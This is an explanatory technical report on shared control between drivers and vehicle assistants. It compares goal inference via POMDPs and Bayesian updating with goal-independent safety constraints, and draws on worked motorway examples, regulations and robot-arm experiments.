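# Shared autonomy in vehicles: inferring the driver's goal or enforcing safety constraints that hold for any goal

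## What does it mean for a driver and a vehicle to share control?

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated system both influence a vehicle's motion at the same time. For example, a car's steering motor may turn the wheel slightly to nudge the car towards the middle of the lane while the driver is also steering. This report uses "assistant" for any such automated system, whatever its design. Automotive engineers usually call the arrangement "shared control", which *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) treats as the traditional name for shared autonomy.

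An assistant can estimate what the driver is trying to do and help with that, or it can block commands that would lead to a crash, whatever the driver's goal. The choice matters because drivers rarely state their goals, and an assistant that infers the wrong one steers the car somewhere the driver does not want to go.

### Sharing, trading and full automation

The engineers Sheridan and Verplank first defined shared control in 1978 as human and machine "working on the same task and at the same time". *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with traded control, in which driver and machine do the same task at different times. Most of the advanced systems on sale when the review was written used traded control. The car steers until the driver takes the wheel back, but drivers come to trust it too much and then fail to resume control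 at short notice.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared shared and traded control in a driving simulator. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering. Under shared control, driver and motor could both turn the wheel throughout. Under traded control, the motor stopped steering once the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque, and gradually resumed after the driver had stayed below that for a second. In every automated trial, the car at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and kept a somewhat longer time to collision. That fits the idea that drivers who are already steering respond faster, but the evidence is weaker than it looks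 because the researchers timed the response by a different signal in each condition and their traded version lacked takeover requests. They also regard results from this small, young university sample as preliminary.

Marcano and colleagues adopt a stricter definition than Sheridan and Verplank's. It requires the driver and machine to act continuously on the same specific task, each sensing and responding, and each must be able to do the task alone under ideal conditions. A lane-departure warning doesn't qualify because it does not control the car. Anti-lock brakes don't qualify because no driver could do the same job. A car that works the pedals while the driver steers is also excluded, since the two are doing separate tasks.

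An assistant that only prevents collisions is harder to classify. If it brakes only in rare emergencies, it is more like an airbag than a form of shared control, and the engineering body SAE International, in its summary sheet *automated driving*, excludes such momentary interventions from its levels of automation. But an assistant can also check every command the driver gives and pass nearly all of them through unchanged. It then counts as shared autonomy in the broad sense, because its influence is continuous even though its corrections are rare.

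UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets international rules for cars that assist with steering and speed together. Under these rules, the system supports the driver without replacing them, and the driver remains responsible. A fully automated driving system performs the entire task without the driver, within the conditions its makers specify. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for these systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

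### A lorry, an exit and an unknown intention

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a motorway. A lorry is 50 metres ahead, travelling at 15 m/s, and an exit is 300 metres ahead. If neither vehicle changes speed or lane, the car will reach the lorry in 10 seconds.

The driver may want to slow down and follow the lorry, overtake it, or take the exit. Each of these is a goal, meaning something the driver is trying to achieve over the next seconds or minutes. If an assistant is built around these three goals, they are its goal set. The driver may also want something outside the set, such as to stop on the hard shoulder because a warning light has come on.

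The goals become incompatible fairly quickly. Suppose the car moves left and passes a 16-metre lorry at a steady 20 m/s. When the car draws level with the exit after 15 seconds, its rear bumper is less than five metres ahead of the lorry's front, which is too close to cut across. Overtaking therefore means giving up the exit, unless the driver speeds up a good deal. Early on, though, the goals can look alike. A driver who lifts off the accelerator might be about to follow the lorry, take the exit or stop.

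### Route, manoeuvre, steering and pedals

Engineers sort driving decisions into three levels. The strategic level covers where to go and which route to take, including which exit to use. The tactical level covers manoeuvres, such as following or overtaking. The operational level covers the steering and pedal work that carries out those manoeuvres. SAE counts only the tactical and operational levels as part of the driving task, and Marcano and colleagues found little shared control at the strategic level.

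Goal inference, which means estimating the driver's goal from control inputs and surroundings, acts mainly at the level of the manoeuvre. The assistant then uses the estimate to help with the steering and pedals. A goal-independent constraint, which is meant to hold for every goal, usually acts directly at this lower level. For example, it might limit how far the driver can steer left at a moment when steering further would hit the car in the next lane. Such a limit can also temporarily rule out a manoeuvre, since a driver who cannot steer left cannot overtake.

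Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Oriented Cooperative Driving Approach*, built an assistant that works at both levels. When the driver signals a lane change, the assistant checks whether the change would be safe. If so, it plans a path that fits the driver's intention. If not, it plans a safe path of its own. It then combines its steering angle with the driver's. They included the upper level, path planning, because a badly chosen path puts the assistant in conflict with the driver even when the driver is doing nothing wrong.

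Regulators now let driver-assistance systems start manoeuvres as well as support them. In January 2026, UN delegates endorsed rules that allow an assisted car to begin overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation, the European Transport Safety Council reported in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). Further amendments to Regulation 171 passed in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). When a car begins to overtake unasked, it sets a goal that the driver must then accept or override.

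### Torque, mixed commands and takeover

In most cars a mechanical linkage joins the steering wheel to the tyres. An assistant can share the steering by driving a motor on that linkage, so that its torque adds to the driver's. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025), which describes a system for teaching advanced driving skills, has the sum in its simplest form:

$$\tau_s = \tau_h + \tau_{sc}$$

Here $\tau_h$ is the torque from the driver's hands, $\tau_{sc}$ is the assistant's torque, and the total $\tau_s$ determines the steering command. The driver feels the assistant's torque through the wheel, so engineers call this haptic shared control. Marcano and colleagues call it coupled control and say that a driver who pushes hard enough has the final authority. The force required depends on the motor and its programming. *Cyber Racing Coach* includes a torque meant to cancel the driver's own, and to the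 extent that it succeeds, the machine has full authority.

A steer-by-wire car has no such linkage. The wheel sends a signal, and a computer sets the angle of the tyres. The assistant can therefore mix the driver's command with its own before the tyres turn, which gives the machine final authority. Marcano and colleagues call this uncoupled control. Both arrangements can annoy drivers. With coupled steering, the driver and the motor push against each other through the wheel whenever their commands differ. Uncoupled steering avoids that physical struggle, but the car may not go where the wheel is pointing, and drivers can feel that they have lost control of it.

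The usual formula for mixing is a weighted average:

$$u = \lambda u_a + (1-\lambda)u_d, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

In blending, the car executes a weighted average of the driver's command $u_d$ and the assistant's command $u_a$, given by $u = (1-\lambda)u_d + \lambda u_a$. The driver has full control when $\lambda = 0$, and the assistant does when $\lambda = 1$. Arbitration is the rule that decides how much authority each of them has, here by setting $\lambda$. It may depend on the time left before a collision, how drowsy the driver seems, or how confident the assistant is about the goal. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) uses confidence to set the weight for a robot, but caps the machine's weight at 0.8 so that the person always keeps some control.

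In a takeover, control switches abruptly, so the assistant has either no authority or all of it. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats this as blending with a step function, where $\lambda$ jumps from 0 to 1 when some condition holds. A system can take over briefly to prevent a crash and then return control to the driver.

Blending two plans can be unsafe even when either plan alone might have been safe. If the driver steers two degrees left to overtake the lorry, but the assistant has guessed that the driver wants to exit and steers two degrees right, the average at $\lambda = 0.5$ is zero and the car continues straight towards the lorry.

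Some designs add a correction to the driver's command without scaling that command down. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (Wu, Zhao and Yu, 2025) does this for acceleration and braking during a lane change, with $u = u_H + u_{AV}$, where $u_H$ is the human input and $u_{AV}$ is the automated one. The driver keeps more authority only if the correction stays small, since a large enough correction cancels the driver's input as completely as $\lambda = 1$ would.

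### Guess the goal, or rule out the danger

An assistant that infers goals assigns a probability to each goal in its set. Behind the lorry, it might assign 70 per cent to overtaking, 20 to following and 10 to taking the exit. It can then start helping several seconds before any danger arises, by picking a gap in the left lane and matching the car's speed to it. This helps if the driver wants to overtake, but a driver who wants the exit has to work against the assistant.

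An assistant that only enforces constraints intervenes when a command becomes dangerous, but it never helps the driver achieve a goal such as overtaking. Regulation 171 treats a collision as imminent when avoiding it would take braking of at least 5 m/s². For a car closing at 5 m/s on a lorry that holds its speed, that point comes at a gap of 2.5 metres. An assistant with that threshold would not intervene for the first nine and a half of the ten seconds. A sensible design would step in earlier, because the lorry might brake. Safe sets and safety filters are used to work out how much earlier, by tracking whether a safe way out still exists.

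Schaff and Walter (2020) argue for constraints in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. The list of possible goals may be large, unknown or changing, and inference often works only once the person is already close to the goal, when help is less useful. But a driver should avoid hitting people and vehicles wherever they are going. An assistant that relies on this constraint can help a driver who changes their mind or invents a goal on the spot. In the lorry case, that would include the driver heading for the hard shoulder, a goal that no belief over three goals can represent. However, some constraints would hinder this driver, such as staying in the lane, which is another of Schaff and Walter's examples.

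Constraints alone are also not enough to define good assistance, because an assistant could keep the car from hitting anything by never letting it move. Schaff and Walter rule this out by requiring the smallest correction that satisfies the constraints, a principle known as minimal intervention. This principle has a drawback when the assistant is also meant to improve the driving. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, a controller that limited its own effort produced a more comfortable lane change than one that did not, but it smoothed traffic less and saved less time.

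### Rewards, costs and policies

Both approaches use the mathematics of the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of making a series of choices when each choice affects what comes next. The state $s$ is the current situation, for instance the positions and speeds of the car and the lorry. An action $a$ is a steering angle and a pedal position. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state includes everything from the past that is relevant to this prediction.

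A reward $R(s,a)$ is a number that scores each step, high for progress and low for harsh braking, say. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in every state. The aim is a policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over everything that might happen under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With ten decisions a second and $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision ten seconds away, at the end of the car's approach to the lorry, carries about 37 per cent of the weight of one happening now, at the start.

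A cost $C(s,a)$ measures something unwanted, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A constrained MDP keeps this cost separate from the reward and looks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$. If a designer subtracted the cost from the reward instead, enough time saved would outweigh a crash.

In this notation the choice between the two approaches comes down to where the goal $g$ appears. The reward for helping a driver depends on it, because moving left is good for overtaking and bad for the exit. When the assistant cannot observe $g$, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden. The cost of a collision does not mention $g$ at all. Schaff and Walter's assistant therefore never estimates it. It sees the driver's action $a_h$, adds a correction $a_r$, and solves

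$$\min_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert a_r\rVert\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_r) > d$$

where $\lVert a_r\rVert$ is the size of the correction, and $J$ here adds up a general reward that would be the same for any goal, such as one for not crashing.

Both expectations average over the driver's behaviour as well as the assistant's. The assistant doesn't need to know the driver's goal, but it must still be trained with real or simulated drivers who behave roughly like those it will assist. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can satisfy it and still allow occasional crashes.

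## How can a system help when it cannot observe the driver's goal?

An assistant that helps with the driver's goal has to act before it can be sure what that goal is. Researchers usually model this problem as a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, call it a hidden-goal MDP, and had in mind assistants such as software that infers which folder a computer user wants. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied the idea to a robot arm that a person moves with joysticks, and goal-inferring assistants still use the main parts of their version.

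### The goal as a hidden part of the state

Let $x$ stand for everything the sensors can measure. The full state is $s=(x,g)$, where $g$ is the driver's goal, such as overtaking the lorry.

At each step the driver makes a steering and pedal input $u$. The assistant observes $u$ and then adds its own action $a$. The car and its surroundings move from state $x$ to state $x'$ with probability $T(x'\mid x,u,a)$. This probability does not depend on the goal, because a car responds to its steering wheel the same way whatever the driver wants. The goal also stays constant from one step to the next.

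The driver's input moves the car and is also the POMDP's observation, from which the assistant infers the goal $g$.

The cost of each step, $c_g(x,u,a)$, depends on the goal. The best policy minimizes the expected total cost under the belief $b(g)$.

Fern and colleagues picture this as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, all with the same states. The assistant starts in one of them without knowing which. If it knew, it would only have to solve that one MDP.

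Designers decide what counts as a goal. *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* (2018) uses a driver-assistance example on a five-lane road, where the driver's hidden intentions include turning and answering a phone, and the assistant can give warnings and advice. Javdani and colleagues treat each object on a table as a goal and allow several ways of grasping it. A goal's cost is then the lowest cost among the ways to achieve it. A car could similarly treat overtaking as one goal, achievable through either of two gaps in the left lane.

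### Reading the goal from the driver's inputs

To learn from an input, the assistant needs to know how likely that input would be under each goal. The most common model assumes that drivers usually choose good inputs for their goal but sometimes choose worse ones:

$$p(u\mid x,g)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(x,u)\big)$$

Here $Q_g(x,u)$ is the value of the input for goal $g$, counting its immediate effect and what the driver can achieve afterwards. Dividing by the sum over all possible inputs turns these values into probabilities. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the driver picks the best input. Aronson and Short (2024) explain in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* that $\beta=0$ describes a driver who acts at random and $\beta=\infty$ one who never makes a mistake. Engineers call a driver who fits this model noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after the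 formula's counterpart in physics.

Suppose the driver behind the lorry can either lift off the accelerator or press it. Lifting off is better by 1.1 units of value if the driver wants to follow, and pressing is better by the same amount if the driver wants to overtake. With $\beta=1$, a driver who wants to follow lifts off with probability 0.75, and one who wants to overtake does so with probability 0.25. Lifting off is therefore three times as likely if the driver wants to follow.

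Bayes' rule combines this likelihood with the previous belief:

$$b_t(g)=\frac{p(u_t\mid x_t,g)\,b_{t-1}(g)}{\sum_{g'}p(u_t\mid x_t,g')\,b_{t-1}(g')}$$

If following and overtaking start out equally likely, one such input changes the odds from 1:1 to 3:1 in favour of following. A second makes them 9:1 and a third 27:1. The belief in following is then 27/28, or about 96 per cent.

That is a lot of confidence to get from three inputs. The formula treats each input as new evidence, but at ten decisions a second the three inputs take only 0.3 seconds, and a driver who keeps a foot off the pedal for that long has probably made just one decision. Confidence also depends on $\beta$. Doubling it to 2 raises the likelihood ratio in favor of following from three to nine for a single input, so an assistant that overestimates the driver's precision becomes too confident too quickly.

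The assistant also has to avoid treating its own actions as evidence of the driver's goal. If it slows the car because the driver seems likely to want to follow, and then counts the lower speed as a further sign of that goal, its confidence will grow without any new information from the driver. Some earlier methods risked this because they used only the movement's starting point and current position. Javdani and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the person's inputs, each in the state where the person made it.

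Researchers still use this update. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies it to a robot that reveals its belief through its motion, and *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes it as part of the standard pipeline.

### Waiting for confidence or acting on the whole belief

The simplest assistant picks the driver's most probable goal and helps with it when its confidence is high enough. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) call this predict-then-act in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. Some of these systems take over when confidence passes a threshold, and others blend in more assistance as confidence rises. Both give the driver little or no help while the goal is unclear.

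The assistant can instead choose the action with the lowest expected cost over its whole belief about the driver's goal. Behind the lorry, it could commit to following by braking to the lorry's speed, or to overtaking by speeding up for a gap in the left lane. It could also ease off slightly but stay close enough to reach the gap, which suits both goals fairly well. Suppose committing to the right goal has a cost of 0, committing to the wrong one has a cost of 10, and the compromise has a cost of 3 whichever goal the driver has.

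| Action | Cost if the goal is to follow | Cost if the goal is to overtake | Expected cost at 50% follow | Expected cost at 75% follow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Commit to following | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Commit to overtaking | 10 | 0 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Compromise | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If $p$ is the probability of following, committing to following has an expected cost of $10(1-p)$, which is lower than the compromise's expected cost of 3 when $p$ is above 0.7. Likewise, committing to overtaking is best when $p$ is below 0.3, and the compromise is best in between.

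With the inputs described earlier, this assistant compromises at the start and commits to following after the first input, when the belief reaches 75 per cent. A predict-then-act assistant with a threshold of 95 per cent would do nothing until the third input. The expected-cost assistant doesn't always commit earlier, because its threshold depends on the costs. If the wrong commitment had a cost of 30, the compromise would remain best until the belief in one goal passed 90 per cent.

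This approach requires an action that helps with both goals. Javdani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot hand and two objects. When the hand is some way back from both, moving forward brings it closer to either. When it is directly between them, moving towards one takes it away from the other, so the assistant can do little until the person shows a preference. Similarly, when a car is about to reach an exit, the assistant can do little until the driver shows a preference.

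Minimising the average cost across possible goals is different from averaging the commands for those goals. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* averages the commands, weighting the best action for each goal by that goal's probability. In a car, this carries the same danger as blending two opposite steering commands. *Dreaming to Assist* (2024), which infers the intentions of racing drivers, gives the example of going left or right around an obstacle. Minimising the average cost would reject the path down the middle, because hitting the obstacle has a high cost under both goals.

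The robot arm in the original studies did not fully use this advantage. Finding the best action directly was often impossible, so the arm followed the slope of the expected cost. Javdani and colleagues chose simple distance-based costs, so when the arm was far from the objects, it moved towards all of them in proportion to their probabilities. That is reasonable above a table, where the space between two objects is usually empty. A car would need costs that include obstacles and a planner that compares whole manoeuvres.

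### Why an exact solution is out of reach

The table leaves out what the assistant will learn later, which affects the best policy. An action that looks poor now may be worthwhile if the driver's response to it makes the goal clear. An exact planner therefore has to consider the possible sequences of actions and inputs, and the belief each would produce. With five possible inputs and five possible actions at each step, and ten steps a second, one second of driving has $25^{10}$ possible sequences, or about 95 trillion. Real steering and pedal positions are continuous, so there are even more possibilities to consider.

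In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli showed that no reorganisation of this search is likely to help in every case. They proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for such problems, and most doubt that one exists.

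The result holds even when every action has a deterministic effect on the world. For POMDPs in general, deterministic effects make the same question NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is easier. They do not make it easier here because the person may still act at random.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a problem of assistance. The hard problem is to decide whether a logical formula is true when it has the form "for every value of $x_1$ there is a value of $x_2$ such that...", continuing through many variables. Each clause of the formula becomes a possible goal, and the person secretly picks one at random. The person and the assistant then take turns setting the variables, with the person choosing values by coin flip. The assistant earns a reward of 1 if the secret clause turns out true. Its expected reward can be 1 only if the whole formula is true, so a fast way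 to plan perfect assistance would also be a fast way to decide whether these formulas are true.

Fern and Tadepalli call such cases "pathological" because the coin flips give the assistant no information about the secret clause. Drivers, however, usually reveal their goals as they drive. The theorem makes it very unlikely that any fast method is optimal for every problem, but an approximation could still work well with ordinary drivers.

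They also prove a more encouraging result for a narrower problem, in which the assistant offers help at each step and the person can ignore a bad offer without penalty. The assistant offers the help that suits the largest share, by probability, of the goals still possible. Each refusal eliminates at least half of the remaining probability. If the assistant starts by treating all goals as equally likely, the person will refuse at most once with three goals and at most three times with eight. A car that suggests a lane change on a screen could come close to meeting these conditions, but one that turns the wheel could not, because the driver has to undo a wrong guess.

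### Planning as if the doubt were about to end

Javdani and colleagues approximate the POMDP with a shortcut called QMDP or hindsight optimisation, which they trace to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. Let $L_g(x,u,a)$ be the total cost, from now on, of taking action $a$ and then acting perfectly for a known goal $g$. QMDP weights these costs by the belief and adds them up:

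$$L(b,x,u,a)=\sum_g b(g)\,L_g(x,u,a)$$

The assistant takes the action with the lowest total. This is much easier than solving the POMDP, because each $L_g$ comes from an ordinary MDP in which the goal is known. The comparison in the lorry example was a QMDP calculation, provided each cost in the table includes everything that follows the action.

QMDP is limited by its assumption that the goal will become known immediately after the present step. This is the best case, so QMDP can underestimate the true cost but never overestimate it. QMDP also never acts to gather information, because it assumes the information is about to arrive anyway.

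Suppose the driver is behind the lorry and will give no useful clue for the next ten steps. Each step of waiting adds a penalty of 0.5. The assistant could instead nudge the wheel to the left and see whether the driver resists, which adds a penalty of 1 but reveals the goal. Once the goal is known, there are no further penalties. QMDP compares the penalty of 1 for nudging with the 0.5 for waiting one step, so it waits, and it repeats this choice at every step. After ten steps the penalty for waiting totals 5, compared with 1 for a single nudge at the start.

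Javdani and colleagues argue that an assistant in shared autonomy has little need to probe for the user's goal, because people provide inputs all the time and it can learn from those. People would also probably find constant prompting frustrating, and few drivers would welcome a car that tugged at the wheel to see how they reacted. But the argument is weaker on a motorway than with a joystick, because a driver can wait behind a lorry for a minute until a gap appears and give hardly any sign of wanting to overtake.

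Fern and colleagues measured the benefit of looking further ahead, using a computer game in which an assistant opens doors for a player on a grid. Twelve students needed 55 per cent fewer actions with an assistant that used a method closely related to QMDP. Opening doors at random would have saved 25 per cent, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78 per cent. In simulations based on the students' behaviour, looking three steps further ahead raised the saving from 54 to 62 per cent, but it also raised the time for each decision from about 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. A car at 20 m/s covers 52 metres in 2.6 seconds, slightly more than the gap to the lorry. Computers are faster now, but the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

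The robot arm's assistant, by contrast, could update its belief and choose an action 50 times a second. It was this fast partly because the researchers made another simplifying assumption when computing each $L_g$, that the person would stop giving inputs and let the arm finish the task alone.

### The robot-arm experiments

Javdani and colleagues first tested the method on ten people with experience in robotics. Each used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with the expected-cost assistant and once with a predict-then-act assistant that blended its commands with the person's. Both assistants used the same algorithm to predict the goal, but the blending assistant's confidence depended on the distance to the nearest grasping position, so it gave no help until the hand was fairly close to an object.

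People finished faster and moved the joysticks less with the expected-cost assistant than with blending, and both differences were statistically significant. Yet they tended to prefer blending, with an average rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the expected-cost assistant), where 4 meant no preference. With so few people, this preference could have been chance, but they also reported feeling significantly more in control with blending. One participant disliked the feeling that the expected-cost assistant had "a mind of its own".

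The recordings suggest why preferences were split. Some of those who liked the expected-cost assistant let the arm do most of the moving and only corrected its direction. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm. For one of them, the researchers calculated how the arm would have moved had it known the goal from the start, and the person's inputs would sometimes have opposed those movements too. Even with the right object, the assistant would have moved toward it differently than the person wanted. A driver could have the same complaint about an assistant that correctly infers that the driver wants to overtake but pulls out earlier than the driver would.

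The second experiment, by Javdani and colleagues in 2017, used a harder task. They recruited 23 able-bodied people to position a fork above one of three bites of food, using a commercial assistive arm. The joystick could control only two directions of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: direct control, blending, the expected-cost assistant and full autonomy. The researchers excluded one person from the analysis who had not understood the instructions.

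Blending did poorly, assisting only 31 per cent of the time on average and taking 29.4 seconds to first become confident enough to help. With the expected-cost assistant, the whole task took 18.5 seconds on average. This was significantly faster than with either blending or direct control. The expected-cost assistant also had a higher success rate than both, though the difference from blending was only just significant ($p=0.0498$). Blending was not significantly better than direct control in speed or success rate.

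The expected-cost assistant did better mostly because it could help earlier. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which people had to do before they could move it towards a particular bite. All three bites required the same turn, so the expected-cost assistant could make it without knowing which one the person wanted. The blending assistant became confident enough to help only after the person had turned the fork. A different measure of confidence might have let it start sooner, so the 31 per cent is a result for this system and not a limit on predict-then-act in general.

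This time people ranked the expected-cost assistant above blending, although they again felt less in control with it. On average they also ranked direct control above both blending and full autonomy, but those differences were not significant. When the camera misjudged the position of a bite, the expected-cost assistant kept moving the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it.

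In a third experiment, a person tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped them. Javdani and colleagues count this as shared autonomy, although the person and robot moved independently and did not control a single machine. The expected-cost robot never came within 8 centimetres of the person's hand, whereas a predict-then-act robot was that close 0.44 per cent of the time. But the expected-cost robot took longer to finish, at 66 seconds against 61, because it kept revising its movements.

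These experiments show that an assistant can be useful before it knows the goal, especially when the hard part of the task is the same for every goal. They are weaker evidence about driving, because the arm could pause above the table while the person decided, whereas a car approaching a lorry has limited time to respond. The arm's objective also did not penalise collisions.

### What the designers have to know beforehand

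In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) point out that inferring the goal usually requires designers to know the possible goals, how people act when pursuing each one, and how the world responds. It also requires the goal to stay fixed.

The list of goals matters because Bayes' rule only moves probability between the goals on it. If the list contains only following, overtaking and exiting, a driver who wants the hard shoulder will look like someone who wants one of those three. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) therefore holds that the designer must make sure the list includes the person's true goal before inference can help. Fern and colleagues, however, say that designers can often list enough goals for the assistant to be useful, even if the list is incomplete.

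The driver model can fail even when the goal is on the list, because the Boltzmann model treats errors as random and real drivers have habits. A driver who always lifts off the accelerator to check the mirrors before overtaking will, at that moment, look like someone who wants to follow. Reddy and colleagues note that such systematic departures from the best action can stop the usual methods from recovering what the person wants.

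An assistant can learn some of these habits. Fern and colleagues start with the Boltzmann model and treat its predictions as a number of imaginary observations, to which they add real ones. Suppose the model gives a 25 per cent chance that a driver who is about to overtake will first lift off the accelerator, and the designer counts this prediction as ten observations. If the driver then lifts off before eight of the next ten overtakes, the estimate rises to $(2.5+8)/20$, or about 53 per cent. To update the estimate, the assistant must find out afterwards what the driver's goal was. That is easy if the car overtook, unless the assistant led the driver to overtake by helping with the wrong goal.

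The driver model also doesn't account for how drivers respond to the assistant. Javdani and colleagues assumed that people choose their inputs as if they were getting no help, but some participants in their grasping study changed strategy to take advantage of the help. Aronson and Short report that people explore how an assistant behaves and adjust their inputs to get what they want from it. A driver who has learned that a small movement of the wheel will start a lane change may move the wheel only that much, which would count as weak evidence of the driver's goal under the model.

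The dynamics $T$ must describe the other traffic as well as the car. On a motorway, this includes whether the lorry will brake and whether someone in the left lane will close the gap, so a mistake about another driver can make the wrong manoeuvre look like a good choice. Reddy and colleagues avoid needing this model by having the assistant learn the value of actions from experience. The most general version of their method also needs no goal set or driver model. Instead, the assistant needs feedback during training, such as the person indicating at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded.

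The belief update treats the driver's goal as fixed, so it gives old inputs the same weight as new ones. If a driver who has been following a lorry decides to overtake, the new inputs must outweigh all the earlier evidence for following before the system rates overtaking as more likely.

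## How do vehicles infer what the driver is trying to do, and how much does it help?

Most goal-inferring assistants for vehicles simplify the POMDP by picking the single most likely goal and helping the driver reach it, as in predict-then-act. The assistants differ most in the set of goals they consider, which ranges from two manoeuvres to anything a computer can describe in words.

### Keep the lane or change it

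When a driver wants to change lanes, a lane-keeping motor resists by steering the car back towards the middle of the lane. *Intention-Based Lane Changing and Lane Keeping Haptic Guidance Steering System* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that detects an intended lane change and then helps with it. The system distinguishes two goals, keeping the lane and changing it.

The system measures how far the driver's head has turned, the steering-wheel angle, and the car's speed, acceleration, heading and distance from the next lane. A neural network designed for sequences uses the last three seconds of these measurements to predict whether the car will cross a lane boundary in the next three. The head angle is useful because drivers tend to check their mirrors before they steer.

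Yan and colleagues trained the network on simulator drives by nine people, who made 432 lane changes in total. Its predictions were 94.8 per cent accurate on test data from three of the same people, so the figure doesn't show how well it would work for new drivers. The figure also depends on how often no lane change was coming. If a driver changes lanes once a minute, three seconds in every sixty come just before a lane change, and a detector that never predicted a lane change would be right 95 per cent of the time.

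When the network predicts a lane change, the system plans a smooth curve into the next lane and the motor turns the wheel to follow it. It also checks continuously whether the driver agrees. If the driver's torque and the motor's point in opposite directions, and a measure of their effort over the last second differs by more than a threshold, the system treats the two as following different paths. It then fades out its own torque by multiplying it by a gain:

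$$K(t)=\frac{K_0}{2}\Big(1-\tanh\big(4(t-1)\big)\Big)$$

Here $K_0$ is the gain when the disagreement begins and $t$ is the number of seconds since then. The gain is still 98 per cent of $K_0$ after half a second, falls to half after one second and is close to zero after two. At 70 km/h the car travels 19 metres before the torque halves. Once the gain reaches zero, the system plans a path along the current lane and starts again.

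Twelve people tried the system on a straight simulated expressway. They drove once without help and six times with it, once for each combination of two torque strengths and three planned lane-change durations (four, six and eight seconds). Drivers kept a steadier position in the lane with either strength, and five of the six versions shortened lane changes. Only the version with strong torque and an eight-second lane change significantly reduced how far the car overshot its new position. Mental workload did not change significantly. Everyone drove without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

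In one recorded case, the network wrongly predicted a lane change and the motor began steering towards the other lane. The driver resisted, the torque faded, and the system went back to keeping the lane. Yan and colleagues report that the system responded correctly every time it detected a disagreement, but this result doesn't count any disagreements it failed to detect.

### Comparing the driver's inputs with ready-made plans

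An assistant can also recognise a manoeuvre by working out how it would carry out each one and checking which plan the driver's inputs resemble. Weiss and Gerdes, in *Follow My Lead*, did this with three manoeuvres: keeping the lane, following a slower car and passing it. Several times a second, in effect, the computer has a fresh plan of steering, acceleration and braking for each manoeuvre that is currently possible. It gives each plan a cost and picks the lowest:

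$$J_{\text{infer}}=\sum_i\big(J^i_{\text{force}}+J^i_{\text{steer}}\big)+J_{\text{hyst}}+J_{\text{signal}}$$

The first two terms measure how far the plan departs from the driver's pedal and steering inputs, weighting the earliest steps most heavily. $J_{\text{hyst}}$ penalises rapid switching between manoeuvres, and $J_{\text{signal}}$ gradually lowers the cost of the manoeuvre that matches the turn signal. The system keeps no belief over the driver's possible goals, so it relies mainly on the switching penalty to avoid switching manoeuvres with every small movement of the wheel.

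After choosing a plan, the assistant applies a steering torque in proportion to the difference between the planned wheel angle and the driver's. The same difference produces more torque as the car nears a collision or the edge of the road. With the pedals, however, the car executes the planned acceleration or braking, which the planner keeps close to the driver's input unless there is a reason to depart from it.

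Weiss and Gerdes tested this in a full-sized car on a test pad, with virtual traffic displayed to the driver. In one run, the driver caught up with a virtual car travelling at 14 mph (about 23 km/h) and wanted to pass. The driver had to accelerate and steer left a couple of times before the system recognised this intention, and until then the motor resisted. On the next attempt, the driver used the turn signal first, and smaller movements were enough. The system then helped the driver avoid an oncoming car and complete the pass. The test demonstrated that the design works on a real vehicle, but there were no participant statistics to show how much it helps.

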